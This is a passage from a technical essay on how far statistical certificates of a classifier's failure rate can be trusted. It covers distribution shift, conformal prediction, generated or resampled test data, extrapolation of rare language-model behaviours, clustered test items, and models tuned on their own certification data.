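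Sinha and colleagues' theorem about D adds a term for sampling error. Because the training data also determined the network, this term has to cover every network of the same design at once, and it grows with the number of parameters. They say that the resulting bounds may be too large for security-critical applications, and their plots of the certificate omit the term. A developer with images not used in training can make the term much smaller. If the network and γ are fixed in advance and the loss lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality adds only 1.5 percentage points for 10,000 images at 99% confidence.

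### Losses that are not smooth

A pass/fail loss jumps from 0 to 1, so it meets no smoothness condition. Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, derives bounds that don't need one. Chu starts with the largest rise in loss that moving any one data point by up to a distance t can cause. Plotted against t, this maximum is a rising curve. Chu then takes the lowest concave curve (one that never bends upwards) that stays on or above it. The height of this concave curve at the stated average movement w is an upper bound on the rise in average loss.

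For a network that classifies every data point correctly up to radius ρ, the first curve is 0 up to ρ and then jumps to 1. The lowest concave curve above it rises in a straight line from 0 and reaches 1 at ρ. Its height at w is w/ρ, the same bound as before. For the root-mean-square movement that Sinha and colleagues limit, the bound is (w/ρ)², so a bound of 10⁻⁴ allows w up to ρ/100.

Chu also considers a version of the distance that limits the largest movement, rather than the average, to ρ. The worst failure rate is then essentially the share of data points that fail a local check at radius ρ. Counting each data point once therefore already gives a distributionally robust certificate for the dataset, covering every distribution produced by shifting each image by up to ρ.

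Chu's upper bound is fragile because it depends on the worst data point. Suppose that one of the 10,000 images is safe only up to ρ/100 and all the others are safe up to ρ. The straight line now reaches 1 at ρ/100, so an average movement of ρ/100 gives a bound of 100%. For the same movement, a penalty formula like that of Sinha and colleagues, with a penalty of 1/ρ per unit of plain distance, gives 1.01%, because one weak image can add at most a ten-thousandth to the average. For a pass-or-fail loss, this formula needs only a safe radius for each image, which a formal verifier can provide.

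Finding the exact curve is often intractable for a deep network, so Chu calculates a bounding curve for each layer and combines the curves. The rules for calculating these bounds cover normalisation and attention layers, which are standard in language models.

### Whether the distance should also cover the sampling error

If the set of distributions around the dataset were wide enough to contain D itself, the stated distance would account for both the finite sample and any later change. With Wasserstein distance, the required width shrinks at the rate N^(−1/d) for N points in d dimensions, as Chu notes. For MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, the width with 10,000 images would be only about 1% smaller than with one, and halving it would take 2⁷⁸⁴ times as many images. The true rate is probably better because handwriting varies in far fewer than 784 independent ways, but even in ten dimensions,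 10,000 images shrink the width only by a factor of about 2.5. Hellinger distance is worse, since Weber and colleagues point out that any continuous distribution lies at distance 1 from the dataset.

Sinha and colleagues and Weber and colleagues therefore centre the set on D and use ordinary statistics for the sampling error. This is much cheaper because it requires estimating only the average of one loss, not the whole distribution. The same approach works with the exact binomial bound. Suppose that all 10,000 images pass a check that requires the correct label everywhere within ρ. At 99% confidence, at most 0.046% of D fails the check. An input that the network misclassifies under Q either started from one of those inputs or moved further than ρ, so the error rate under Q is at most

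0.046% + w/ρ.

With w = ρ/100, this is 1.05%. Of this, 0.046% comes from the finite dataset and the rest from the assumption about use. Distributional robustness thus does not reduce the number of independent points a developer needs.

Estimating w by comparing the dataset with a sample collected in deployment has the same problem in high dimensions. Two samples of 10,000 images from the same distribution can appear far apart because the images in one sample have no close match in the other.

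### Conformal prediction when the data drift

The certificates described so far assume that D stays fixed while the data are collected. Conformal prediction offers a way to handle gradual change. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed it to give each prediction an interval that contains the true answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The developer runs a trained model on n held-out points, records the size of each error, and sorts the errors. With 99 points and a target of 90%, the interval extends from the new prediction by the 90th smallest error in each direction. If all 100 points, including the new one, are exchangeable, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it is among the lowest 90 with probability at least 90%.

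Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, bound the damage when exchangeability fails. They give each held-out point i a weight w_i between 0 and 1, chosen without looking at the data, so that points from more relevant conditions count for more. The chance that the interval contains the true answer then falls short of the target by at most

Σ (from i = 1 to n) w_i d_i / (1 + Σ (from j = 1 to n) w_j).

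Here d_i is the total variation distance between the sequence of errors and the same sequence after swapping point i with the new point. If the swap makes no detectable difference, point i adds nothing to the loss. The bound depends only on the errors, so a change in features that the model ignores may add nothing to the loss either.

If all the held-out points come from D and the new one comes independently from Q, the theorem allows a loss of almost 2Λ when Λ is small. The basic inequality for total variation bounds the loss by Λ, so the theorem has no advantage here. It is more useful when the distribution drifts. If a point k steps old gets weight 0.99^k and the distribution moves by at most 0.0001 in total variation at each step, the loss is at most 2 percentage points. With the same weights, the loss after a sudden and complete change is at most 13% once 200 new points have arrived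 and 0.7% after 500.

Barber and colleagues tested the method on 3,444 records of electricity use in Australia from 1996 to 1999, predicting how much electricity two states would exchange. With a target of 90%, ordinary conformal intervals contained the true value 85.2% of the time. The weights raised this to 89.0%, and it rose to 89.3% when they also gave recent data more weight in fitting the model. When they shuffled the records, the ordinary intervals reached 89.9%, which shows that the order of the data had caused the shortfall.

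Giving old data less weight makes rare failures harder to rule out. With weights of 0.99^k, the held-out points have a total weight of at most 99, and the method treats the new point as an infinitely large error with weight 1. The interval is therefore infinitely wide for any permitted error rate below 1%, however much data the developer has. Barber and colleagues also warn that adding a loss to a very low error rate can raise it many times over. The same happens if a developer ranks images by robustness instead of by error. A new input from the same source is less robust than all 10,000 held-out images with probability at most 1/10,001, but if the source has shifted by 0.01, the bound is again 0.0101.

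The data do not provide the distances d_i. According to Barber and colleagues, a developer usually needs only a rough idea of the change, such as that it is gradual, to choose sensible weights. That is enough for the method to work well, but calculating the guarantee requires a numerical value for the drift. They leave open whether a method could detect from the data when the loss is likely to be large.

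### A chosen radius

One weakness of all these certificates is that the developer chooses the distance, Λ. After 10,000 clean results, a developer who needs to report a failure rate below 0.1% can set Λ to 0.0005, while a more cautious one can set it to 0.02 and report 2.05%. Both calculations are correct, and nothing in the dataset favours either choice. A critic can reasonably object that the reported failure rate looks precise but depends on a guess about future inputs.

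Defenders can answer that every certificate depends on such a guess. A developer who applies the plain count to inputs in use is assuming that Λ is zero, usually without saying so. If the developer states a distance, an assessor can dispute it and recalculate the bound for a different value in seconds.

This reply is convincing as long as the developer does not present the chosen distance as a measurement. The developer would do better to start from the failure rate users can accept and report how much change the certificate tolerates. If the limit is 1%, a certificate based on 10,000 clean images tolerates a total variation distance of 0.0095, or slightly less than one input in a hundred from an entirely new source. If the limit is 0.1%, it tolerates about one such input in 1,850. The developer can report these figures without choosing a radius, but needs evidence about the inputs in use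 to show that the change stays within them.

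## Whether draws made from a dataset add information

A developer who checks each of the 10,000 images once has 10,000 results. Another developer can get a million results from the same images by adding noise to them, or by fitting a generator to them and sampling from it. The two disagree about whether the extra draws justify a smaller ε.

### A million draws from 10,000 images

Suppose that the true failure rate p is exactly 10⁻⁴, and that a noisy copy fails the local check only when its original does. As before, a dataset of ten thousand independent images has a 37% chance of containing no failing image. If it contains none, no copy can fail, so all of a million draws pass. The zero-failure formula with δ = 0.01 then gives an upper bound on p of 4.6 × 10⁻⁶, which is about 22 times too low. Even the weaker certificate "p is below 10⁻⁴" is false. The developer therefore issues a false certificate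 37% of the time, rather than the 1% allowed for.

Drawing more copies hardly lowers the chance of a false certificate. If copies of a failing image always fail, the chance is 37.2% with 46,050 draws, the number that the formula requires for ε = 10⁻⁴, and 36.8% with a million. With 46,050 draws, the program may also miss a failing image that is in the dataset, which accounts for the small difference. The remaining 36.8% comes from the collection of the images, so further draws cannot reduce it.

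| True failure rate | Chance that none of the 10,000 images fails |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 90.5% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 36.8% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 13.5% |
| 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.0% |
| 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0% |

When no image fails, a million copies produce the bound of 4.6 × 10⁻⁶, which is false in every row of the table. The chance of producing this false bound falls to the permitted 1% only when the failure rate reaches about 4.6 × 10⁻⁴, which is the bound the developer would have obtained by counting each image once.

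The bootstrap has the same weakness with rare events. If none of 1,000 points fails, no resampled dataset contains a failure, so the bootstrap interval for the failure rate is [0, 0], while the exact 95% upper bound is about 0.3%. If the true rate is 0.1%, about 37% of datasets of this size produce the interval [0, 0], so a bootstrap interval that should miss the true rate 5% of the time misses it at least 37% of the time. With one failure in 1,000, the bootstrap's 95% upper limit is 0.3% and the exact limit is 0.47%. With 100 failures, the two limits are nearly equal, at 11.6% and 11.7%.

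### A limit for every method that uses only the dataset

Noisy copies are new inputs, so running the network on them provides information that the original 10,000 results did not, but it doesn't remove the limit.

Let D₀ be a distribution on which the network never fails. Let D₁ be a mixture that draws from D₀ with probability 1 − ε and otherwise produces an input on which the network fails, so the failure rate under D₁ is ε. With probability (1 − ε)^n, all n points drawn from D₁ come from the D₀ part, and the dataset then has the same distribution as one drawn from D₀. The developer can add noise, fit a generator or run the network a billion times, but every possible result is then as likely as it would be if the data had been drawn from D₀.

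If a procedure certifies "p is below ε" with probability c under D₀, it therefore issues the same certificate falsely with probability at least c(1 − ε)^n under D₁. A valid procedure needs

c(1 − ε)^n ≤ δ.

For a procedure that always certifies a perfect network, c is 1 and the smallest possible ε is again 4.6 × 10⁻⁴. A developer who is willing to reject perfect networks half the time can lower ε only to 3.9 × 10⁻⁴. The number of draws from the dataset does not appear in the inequality. To get below this limit, the developer needs either more data or an assumption about D that rules out mixtures like D₁.

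### Devroye's criteria for a generated sample

Statisticians who simulate queues and factories met this problem decades ago, because they often have a few recorded measurements and need many more. Devroye (1986), in *Non-Uniform Random Variate Generation*, a textbook on drawing random numbers from a given distribution, has a section on making a new sample from an old one. Devroye calls the problem "obviously unsolvable" if the new points must be independent of the old ones and have exactly the same unknown density. People can instead fit a density estimate to the old points and draw from that. Devroye proposes to judge the result by independence, consistency and indistinguishability.

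Devroye measures how far the new points are from being independent of the old ones by the largest gap, over all pairs of events, between the probability that both occur and the product of their separate probabilities. The gap matters most when somebody builds a system with the old sample and tests it with the new one, which according to Devroye often leads to optimistic evaluations. This would happen if a developer tested a network on images from a generator fitted to the network's own training images. Independence alone does not make the new points useful, though, since a generator that ignores the data and always draws from a uniform distribution is perfectly independent of it.

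A density estimate is consistent if it approaches the true density, whatever that is, as the dataset grows. For kernel density estimates, this requires a bandwidth that shrinks towards zero, but not too fast. Blohm and colleagues add noise of a fixed size, so even with unlimited images their copies would follow a blurred version of D.

Indistinguishability is the most demanding criterion. It can be measured by comparing how many of m genuine draws and how many of m generated draws are expected to fall in the same set of inputs. The largest difference over all sets is m times the total variation distance between the two distributions. Devroye calls an estimate 1-excellent if this difference is at most one point on average. To meet this standard for 1,000 new points, a kernel density estimate needs at least 4 million original points, whatever the kernel, bandwidth or density. For 10,000 new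 points, it needs at least 1.3 billion. These figures follow the convergence rate for one-dimensional data. At that rate, 989,534 new points would need more than 100 trillion original ones, and estimates for images converge far more slowly.

The criterion is stricter than a certificate needs, because it covers every set of inputs and the certificate concerns only those that fail. Averages make a fairer comparison. Devroye shows that the mean of a kernel density estimate equals the mean of the dataset for every bandwidth and every kernel centred on zero, so its error depends only on the n original points. An exercise in the book extends the comparison to the average of any function of the inputs, with a number of new draws "as large as the user can afford". If the function is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, and the program resamples without noise, the estimated failure rate has a variance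 of about

p(1 − p) · (1/n + 1/m).

With 10,000 images and a million draws, the drawing accounts for about 1% of this variance. The choice of images accounts for the rest.

In *Coupled Samples in Simulation* (1990), Devroye again calls the exact problem "an impossible task". He also shows that two samples of size m from different distributions can share most of their points, and that the total variation distance Λ between the distributions determines how many they can share on average. For each position, the computer tosses a coin that lands heads with probability Λ. On tails, it draws one value from the part that the two distributions have in common and puts it in both samples. On heads, it draws a separate value for each. The samples differ in Λm positions on average, and Devroye proves that no other construction can achieve a lower average.

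A generator with Λ = 0.001 therefore produces 989,534 images, of which about 990 would have to be replaced to make a genuine sample. A network with a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ should fail on about 99 of 989,534 genuine draws. All 99 could be among the draws that the generator got wrong, so the network might not fail on any of the generated images.

### Why no estimate is close to every distribution

A better density estimate is not guaranteed to remedy this. In *Distribution and Density Estimation*, Devroye and Györfi (2002) restate a theorem they first published in 1990: for any method of estimating distributions, there is a distribution for which the total variation distance between the estimate and the true distribution stays above 1/4 at every sample size.

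The proof uses numbers with infinitely many digits. At each digit position, the distribution either always puts a 0 or chooses between 0 and 1 with equal probability, and the estimator must determine which. An estimator that misjudges even one position is wrong by at least 1/4 about the probability of a 0 there. A position with random digits is 0 in all n samples with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Because there are infinitely many positions, some random ones are certain to be 0 in every sample. Estimating a failure rate from data that contain no failures poses a similar difficulty.

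Such distributions are artificial. Devroye and Györfi also show that if D has a density, a histogram whose cells shrink at a suitable rate converges to D in total variation, with no further conditions. The empirical distribution also converges to D in total variation if D is discrete, as it is for stored images.

Neither result gives the size of Λ at n = 10,000. *Consistent Density Estimation Under Discrete Mixture Models* (2021) recalls the well-known fact that for any density estimate and any rate of convergence, however slow, there is a density for which the expected error shrinks more slowly. Statisticians must assume conditions such as smoothness or thin tails to give a rate.

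Cohen, Kontorovich and Wolfer (2020), in *Learning discrete distributions with infinite support*, show that a bound can still be calculated from the data when a discrete distribution has infinite support. They use the half-norm of the empirical distribution, which is the square of the sum of the square roots of its probabilities. The typical error is on the scale of the square root of the ratio of the half-norm to n, the number of draws. If 10,000 draws fall evenly on 100 values, this comes to 0.1. If the draws are 10,000 different images, it comes to 1, the largest possible total variation distance, so the bound gives no information.

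### Sample amplification

In *Sample Amplification* (2019), Axelrod, Garg and colleagues prove that a program can sometimes turn n draws from an unknown distribution into a slightly larger set that passes for genuine draws, even when n is far too small to learn the distribution. This result seems at first to contradict the argument above.

They describe the task as a game. An amplifier receives n draws from D and returns m points, where m is larger than n. A verifier then accepts or rejects the m points. The verifier knows D exactly and has unlimited computing power, but never sees the n original draws. It must accept a set of m genuine draws from D at least three-quarters of the time. The amplifier succeeds if every such verifier accepts its set at least two-thirds of the time.

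For a Gaussian distribution in d dimensions with a known covariance and an unknown mean, the amplifier can add about n/√d points to a sample of n. Axelrod and colleagues prove that no amplifier can add more, up to a constant factor. With n = 10,000 and d = 3,072, as for CIFAR-10 images, the formula gives about 180 extra points, ignoring the constant factor. The certificate of Blohm and colleagues requires 979,534 extra points, more than 5,000 times as many.

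The successful amplifier averages the original points to estimate the mean, draws extra points around that estimate, and then shifts the original points slightly. The shift hides the fact that the new points are centred on the average of the old ones. An amplifier that leaves the originals unchanged fails when n is below roughly d/log d. One that discards the originals and returns only new draws around the estimated mean fails at every n, even if it returns no more points than it received. The average of its output contains the error of the original average plus a new error, and in high dimensions a verifier who knows the true mean detects this. Methods that make noisy copies or use learned generators also return only generated points.

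Photographs are much harder to imitate than a Gaussian with one unknown mean. For an arbitrary distribution over k possible values, the limit is about n/√k extra points. There are 256^3,072 possible CIFAR-10 images, so without assumptions about their structure, the limit is far below one extra point.

The paper's simplest example, a coin with an unknown bias, is the closest to a certificate, since each image either passes or fails. From n tosses, an amplifier can add only a fixed fraction of n. If it could produce many times n tosses, counting heads in the enlarged set would give a more accurate estimate of the bias than n tosses allow. Suppose 989,534 results are resampled from 10,000 images, and the true failure rate is p = 10⁻⁴. The verifier expects about 99 failures. The resampled set has none if no image fails, about 99 if exactly one fails, and about 198 if two fail. The count therefore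 looks right only when exactly one image fails, which happens about 37% of the time, well short of two-thirds.

Even successful amplification would not make a certificate valid. Axelrod and colleagues count amplification as successful if the total variation distance between the amplified set and a genuine one is at most 1/3, so a certificate with δ = 0.01 could be false with probability 0.34. If the distance grows in proportion to the number of points added, keeping it to 0.01 would allow about five extra points.

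Axelrod and colleagues say that amplification adds no new information to the data, but it can still help an algorithm that uses the data inefficiently. In one simulation, adding two points made a standard estimator of unexplained variance more accurate. The zero-failure bound does not use the data inefficiently, so amplification cannot improve it in this way.

They also show that if the verifier can see the original data, amplifying the dataset becomes as hard as learning D. An assessor who receives both the developer's 10,000 images and the million copies is such a verifier, and would notice that every new image is an old one with grain added.

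*On the Statistical Complexity of Sample Amplification* (Axelrod, Garg and colleagues, 2022) extends the theory to exponential families, a broad group of standard distributions. It includes examples where amplification requires far fewer or far more than √d points, so the √d figure does not hold in general.

### Failures near passing images

The mixture D₁ contains failures unrelated to the images in the dataset. Failures may instead be scattered among ordinary images, and adding noise to images can then reveal them.

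Suppose that 1% of images are vulnerable, meaning that 1% of the very similar images around them fail the check. Suppose also that D varies around each image in the same way as the added noise. The failure rate is then 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴, and there is a 37% chance that all 10,000 images pass. About 100 of the images are vulnerable, so a million noisy copies include about 10,000 copies of vulnerable images. About 100 of those copies fail, and the developer rightly withholds the certificate. The extra draws add information about how the network behaves near the data points, which is also information about p if D is smooth.

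The same failure rate could come from a type of image that occurs once in 10,000 draws and always fails. Noise will not turn an ordinary photograph into one of these, so testing a million noisy copies will not find these failures if the dataset contains no example. A developer whose 10,000 images all pass cannot tell which pattern the undiscovered failures follow. Many failures among noisy copies would show a problem, but if no copies fail, the developer has ruled out only the scattered pattern, not the separate type. Most of the 230 runs by Blohm and colleagues agreed with results on real test images, but failures of a separate type at this rate would often be missing from the test images too.

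### Extrapolating the tail

A pass shows only that an input met the requirement, while a graded score also shows by how much. If the scores follow a known pattern, the developer can use it to extrapolate beyond the worst input in the dataset. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to language models, whose developers may test a few thousand queries before users send billions.

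Because a model's responses to the same query vary, Jones and colleagues give each query an elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows some unwanted behaviour. A query that produced a refusal in testing may still have an elicitation probability of one in a million. They convert each elicitation probability q into a score,

ψ = −log(−log q),

and rely on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ becomes a straight line for high scores. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it.

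For example, suppose that in a sample of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% have at least 10⁻⁴. On a straight line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here two-thirds. The top 0.01% should then start at 10^(−2.67), or about 0.2%, and the top 0.001%, or one query in 100,000, at about 1.7%.

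In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all asking how to make it. They used 100, 500 or 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To reduce computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer. They compared their forecasts with those of a simpler method that fits a normal curve to the scores of all the test queries.

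| | Line through the ten highest scores | Normal curve through all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the highest probability | 1.7 orders of magnitude | 2.4 orders of magnitude |
| Forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, but 72% of the forecasts from the ten highest scores were within a factor of 10. The forecasts were much better for multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, with an average error of 0.05 in the highest probability. The weakness of the normal curve suggests that RoMA may also be inaccurate, because it too predicts rare failures from a curve fitted to the whole sample.

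These forecasts are useful for deciding where to look for problems, but they are not certificates. They are too low 34% of the time, far above an error probability of 1%, and Jones and colleagues give no uncertainty estimates for individual forecasts. They acknowledge that using ten scores makes the fit sensitive to which queries were tested, and that the test set may be too small to show the true tail. They also assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and their deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the test sets.

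A developer of an image classifier could fit a similar line to the ten smallest distances at which an attack changes the predicted class. The line might predict the smallest such distance among a million ordinary images. It could not predict failures on a separate type of image, because none of the ten distances would come from that type.

### Combining predictions with real results

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, treats model-generated evidence more cautiously. It suits cases where true results are hard to obtain but predictions are easy to produce. The developer averages the predictions over a very large set of inputs, then corrects that average by the mean difference between results and predictions on a smaller set where both are known. The confidence interval remains valid even if the predictions are poor, although it is then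 no narrower than one computed without them.

For a robustness check, the slow result could come from a formal verifier and the prediction from a quick attack. Suppose that 10% of images fail and that the attack disagrees with the verifier on 2% of images, equally often in each direction. With 1,000 verified images, the standard error of the failure rate is 0.95 percentage points. Adding the attack's results on a very large number of further images reduces it to about 0.45 points, as if the developer had verified 4,500 images.

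The gain disappears when failures are very rare. An image that fails the verifier either fails the quick attack too or is one the attack missed. The extra images can show that the first group is very small, but only the verified images give evidence about the second group. Even if the attack missed nothing on 10,000 verified images, the 99% confidence bound on the share it misses is still 4.6 × 10⁻⁴.

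The further images must also be real draws from D. If they come from a generator, the correction must also cover the difference between generated and real images, and the developer has only 10,000 real images to measure it with. Without some way of pairing real and generated images, the uncertainty is again what it would be with the real images alone.

### How much of a distribution generators reproduce

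A developer who wants to rely on a generator can at least test how varied its images are. In *Do GANs Learn the Distribution?* (2018), Arora, Risteski and Zhang used the birthday paradox, which is that two people in a group of only 23 will share a birthday about half the time. Similarly, if a generator can produce only N different images, a batch of slightly more than √N should contain a duplicate about half the time. They tested generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn by trying to fool a second network that separates real images from generated ones. In batches of about 400 faces from a common type of GAN, near-duplicates appeared at least half the time. That suggests the GAN could produce roughly 400², or 160,000, different faces, fewer than the roughly 200,000 photographs in its training set.

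Another test trains a classifier only on generated images and measures its accuracy on real ones. Ravuri and Vinyals ran this test on ImageNet in 2019. A classifier trained on real photographs was 73.1% accurate, while one trained on images from BigGAN-deep, then a leading GAN, was 42.7% accurate. In 2023, Azizi, Kornblith and colleagues reached 69.2% with a diffusion model, which makes an image by removing noise in many small steps. They started from a model already trained on a huge collection of captioned pictures, so some of the improvement came from data outside ImageNet.

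Kadkhodaie, Guth and colleagues (2024) tested how much a generator depends on its particular training images by training two diffusion models on separate sets of faces. With small sets, each model reproduced its own training images. With 100,000 faces each, the two models turned the same starting noise into nearly identical new faces. This is good evidence that a generator can learn more than a list of examples. But two models of the same design can also leave out the same rare images. Each model also had ten times as many training images as the developer in the example.

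None of these tests is sensitive enough for a certificate with ε = 10⁻⁴. Suppose a generator never produces a type of image that makes up one in 10,000 real images. A classifier trained on its output loses at most 0.01 percentage points of accuracy by misclassifying that type. Comparing the generated images with real ones would reveal the omission only if the real ones included that type.

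## Whether the data points are independent

The bound of 0.046% for 10,000 clean images assumes that the images are independent draws from D. Datasets seldom meet this assumption. Collectors take many frames from one video, many scans from one patient or many digits from one writer, and a picture that several websites have copied can enter a dataset more than once. The developer can also create dependence later by adjusting the model until it passes the test on the same points used to certify it.

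### Clusters and the effective sample size

Suppose that the dataset consists of clusters of m points, that results from different clusters are independent, and that any two results from the same cluster have correlation r. If one result has variance v, the total for a cluster has variance mv + m(m − 1)rv, because each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs adds rv. Without the correlation it would be mv. Clustering therefore multiplies the variance of the estimated failure rate by

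1 + (m − 1)r.

Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size.

In the extreme case, the 10,000 images are frames from 100 video clips, and the 100 frames of a clip always pass or fail together. Then r is 1 and the effective sample size is 100. If every frame passes, the 99% bound is 1 − 0.01^(1/100), or about 0.045. A developer who treats the frames as independent reports 0.00046, almost a hundred times too low.

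| Correlation r within a clip | Design effect | Effective sample size | 99% bound if all frames pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.046% |
| 0.01 | 1.99 | 5,025 | 0.092% |
| 0.1 | 10.9 | 917 | 0.50% |
| 0.5 | 50.5 | 198 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 4.5% |

Even a correlation of 0.01, which most people would ignore, doubles the bound when clusters are this large.

The design effect concerns variance, whereas the zero-failure bound depends on the probability that a sample contains no failures. The two agree well in this example. For r = 0.1, failures are hardest to detect when a few clips each fail on about a tenth of their frames. In that case, 10,000 passes rule out failure rates above 0.47%, compared with 0.50% in the table.

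The developer cannot estimate r from a sample in which every point passes, because the results do not vary and their correlation is undefined. The estimate has to come from another source, such as an earlier model that failed on some points or a graded score like the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Otherwise the safe choice is to assume that r is 1 and use the number of clips as the sample size.

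### Near-duplicate photographs and shared writers

Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, searched for repeated images in CIFAR-10 and its sister dataset CIFAR-100. They trained a small network on the training images and used its internal features to find the training image closest to each test image. One person inspected the pairs, starting with the closest, and stopped after 20 pairs in a row showed different scenes. Most of the duplicates came from the same camera shot with changes in colour, scale or position, so a search for identical pixels would have missed them.

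"Do We Train on Test Data? Purging CIFAR of Near-Duplicates" found 286 duplicates between the test and training sets of CIFAR-10 and 39 within the test set, together about 3.3% of the test images. For CIFAR-100 it found 891 and 104, or 10%. Duplicates within the test set reduce the number of independent points, but 39 of them hardly matter. Duplicates of training images are more misleading because the network has already learned them. ResNet-110's error rate on these images was 0% for CIFAR-10 and 2.9% for CIFAR-100, compared with 5.3% and 26.1% on the whole test sets.

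Once a developer has found the duplicates, discarding them loosens the bound only slightly. Discarding all 325 from CIFAR-10 leaves 9,675 images, and if these all pass, the bound rises from 0.046% to 0.048%.

Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates with new images from the same source, and the error rate of ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 rose from 5.26% to 5.77%. Duplicates cannot account for all of this rise. The network made 51 more errors after about 325 images were swapped, so it misclassified at least 15% of the replacements, compared with about 5.4% of the images that stayed. The replacements were probably harder than ordinary test images. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) tested the simpler remedy of removing test images that had near-duplicates in a huge training collection, without replacing them, and the results barely changed.

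The search did not cover duplicates within the CIFAR-10 training set, which is where Blohm and colleagues found the images for their certificates.

MNIST has few repeated images, but many of its digits share a writer. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed how the original scans had been processed and traced each digit to its writer. About half of the 10,000 test digits come from 250 high-school students. The other 4,999 come from only 48 employees of the US Census Bureau, about 104 digits each. If all of a writer's digits passed or failed together, 10,000 passes would limit the share of failing writers to 1.5% overall and to about 9% among the employees. The true correlation is surely lower, and Yadav and Bottou remark that the employees' neat digits contribute little to the total error.

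The training set contains digits by another 250 students in random order. When Blohm and colleagues split it into five parts, digits by the same student almost certainly ended up in different parts. Their MNIST certificates therefore apply to new digits by writers already represented in the data, whereas the official test set, which they used for comparison, contains digits by different people.

### Clustered questions in language model tests

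Many tests for language models ask several questions about the same material. DROP has an average of 16 questions per text passage, and MGSM contains 250 school maths problems, each in ten languages. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for such tests. If s_ic is the score on question i of cluster c, and s̄ is the average score, then

SE²_clustered = SE² + (1/n²) · Σ (over clusters c) Σ (over pairs i ≠ j in c) (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄),

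where SE is the ordinary standard error. If a model tends to do well on all the questions about one passage and badly on all those about another, the products are mostly positive and the error bar grows. Miller calculated both versions for Anthropic models of the time. Dividing the number of questions by the square of the ratio gives the effective sample sizes in the last column.

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Clustered error ÷ ordinary error | Effective sample size |
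|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 1,034 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 707 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 2,891 |

The formula works well when there are many clusters and a fair number of failures. If a model answers everything correctly, every difference s_ic − s̄ is zero, and so is the clustered error.

Confidence intervals from small tests can be unreliable even when there are some failures. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated evaluations of 3 to 100 questions in which they knew the true accuracy. Neither the ordinary nor the clustered intervals contained the true accuracy as often as they should. Only a Bayesian model with a separate difficulty for each cluster reached the right coverage at every size, and it had an advantage because the simulated data came from the same model. The coverage is also an average over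 true accuracies spread evenly from 0 to 100%, while a certificate has to be valid at each failure rate, including very low ones.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) has since measured the effect on real results. GSM-Symbolic produces many variants of a school maths problem from one template. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model from 2024, the correlation between variants was 0.74. The standard deviation of its score on 100 problems was 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10. With 10 templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only about half the time.

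Clusters matter less in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories. Qiu used the public results of 129 AI systems, the latest from September 2026, and found a median correlation of about 0.03 between results on tasks from the same repository. Forty tasks from two repositories still gave only as much information as about 26 tasks chosen at random.

Qiu also compared two ways of correcting the intervals. Resampling whole clusters from the evaluated set fails when there are few clusters. With tasks from two repositories, the 95% intervals contained the true score 53% of the time, and with one repository they never did. The other method, taking r from earlier systems or a pilot study, raised coverage to 93–98% for scores based on single attempts. A developer with a clean sample needs this outside evidence, but it may be unreliable for rare failures. When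 Qiu counted a maths problem as failed only if all 16 attempts failed, the estimates of r ranged from 0 to 0.61 depending on the pilot, and coverage fell as low as 76%. Qiu could not tell whether the small pilots or the correction formula caused the shortfall.

### A model adjusted to its own certification data

Even independent images stop being a fair test once the developer uses them to improve the model. Suppose a network fails on 1% of inputs, and so on about 100 of the 10,000 images. The developer trains it on those images until they pass. The network now passes all 10,000, and the zero-failure formula gives an upper bound of 0.046% on its failure rate, but it may still fail on almost 1% of new images.

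*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains why the proof fails when a developer chooses models adaptively. The bound requires a model that does not depend on the held-out data. A developer who picks the best of 100 models fixed beforehand can correct for the selection by dividing δ by 100. This correction does not apply when each result influences which model the developer tries next, because the models are then not fixed beforehand.

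They show that a short description of the feedback can take the place of that list. If the developer has received k bits of information about the held-out data, at most 2^k different models could have resulted. Applying the zero-failure argument to each of N possible models, and adding up the chances of error, gives

ε = 1 − (δ/N)^(1/n).

The bound therefore depends on how much the developer learns from each trial. The table assumes that the final model passes all 10,000 images and that δ is 0.01.

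| What the developer learns before the final trial | Possible final models | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.046% |
| Only that earlier models did not pass, with at most 100 trials | 100 | 0.092% |
| Whether each of up to 50 models beat the best so far, with at most 7 improvements | about 16 million | 0.21% |
| The exact number of failures for each of 10 models | about 10⁴⁰ | 0.96% |
| Which images failed for one model | 2^10,000 | 50% |

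An assessor can therefore let a developer try 100 models, which doubles the bound, provided that the assessor reveals only pass or fail and stops at the first pass. Showing the developer the failed images even once invalidates the certificate, although those images would help most in repairing the model.

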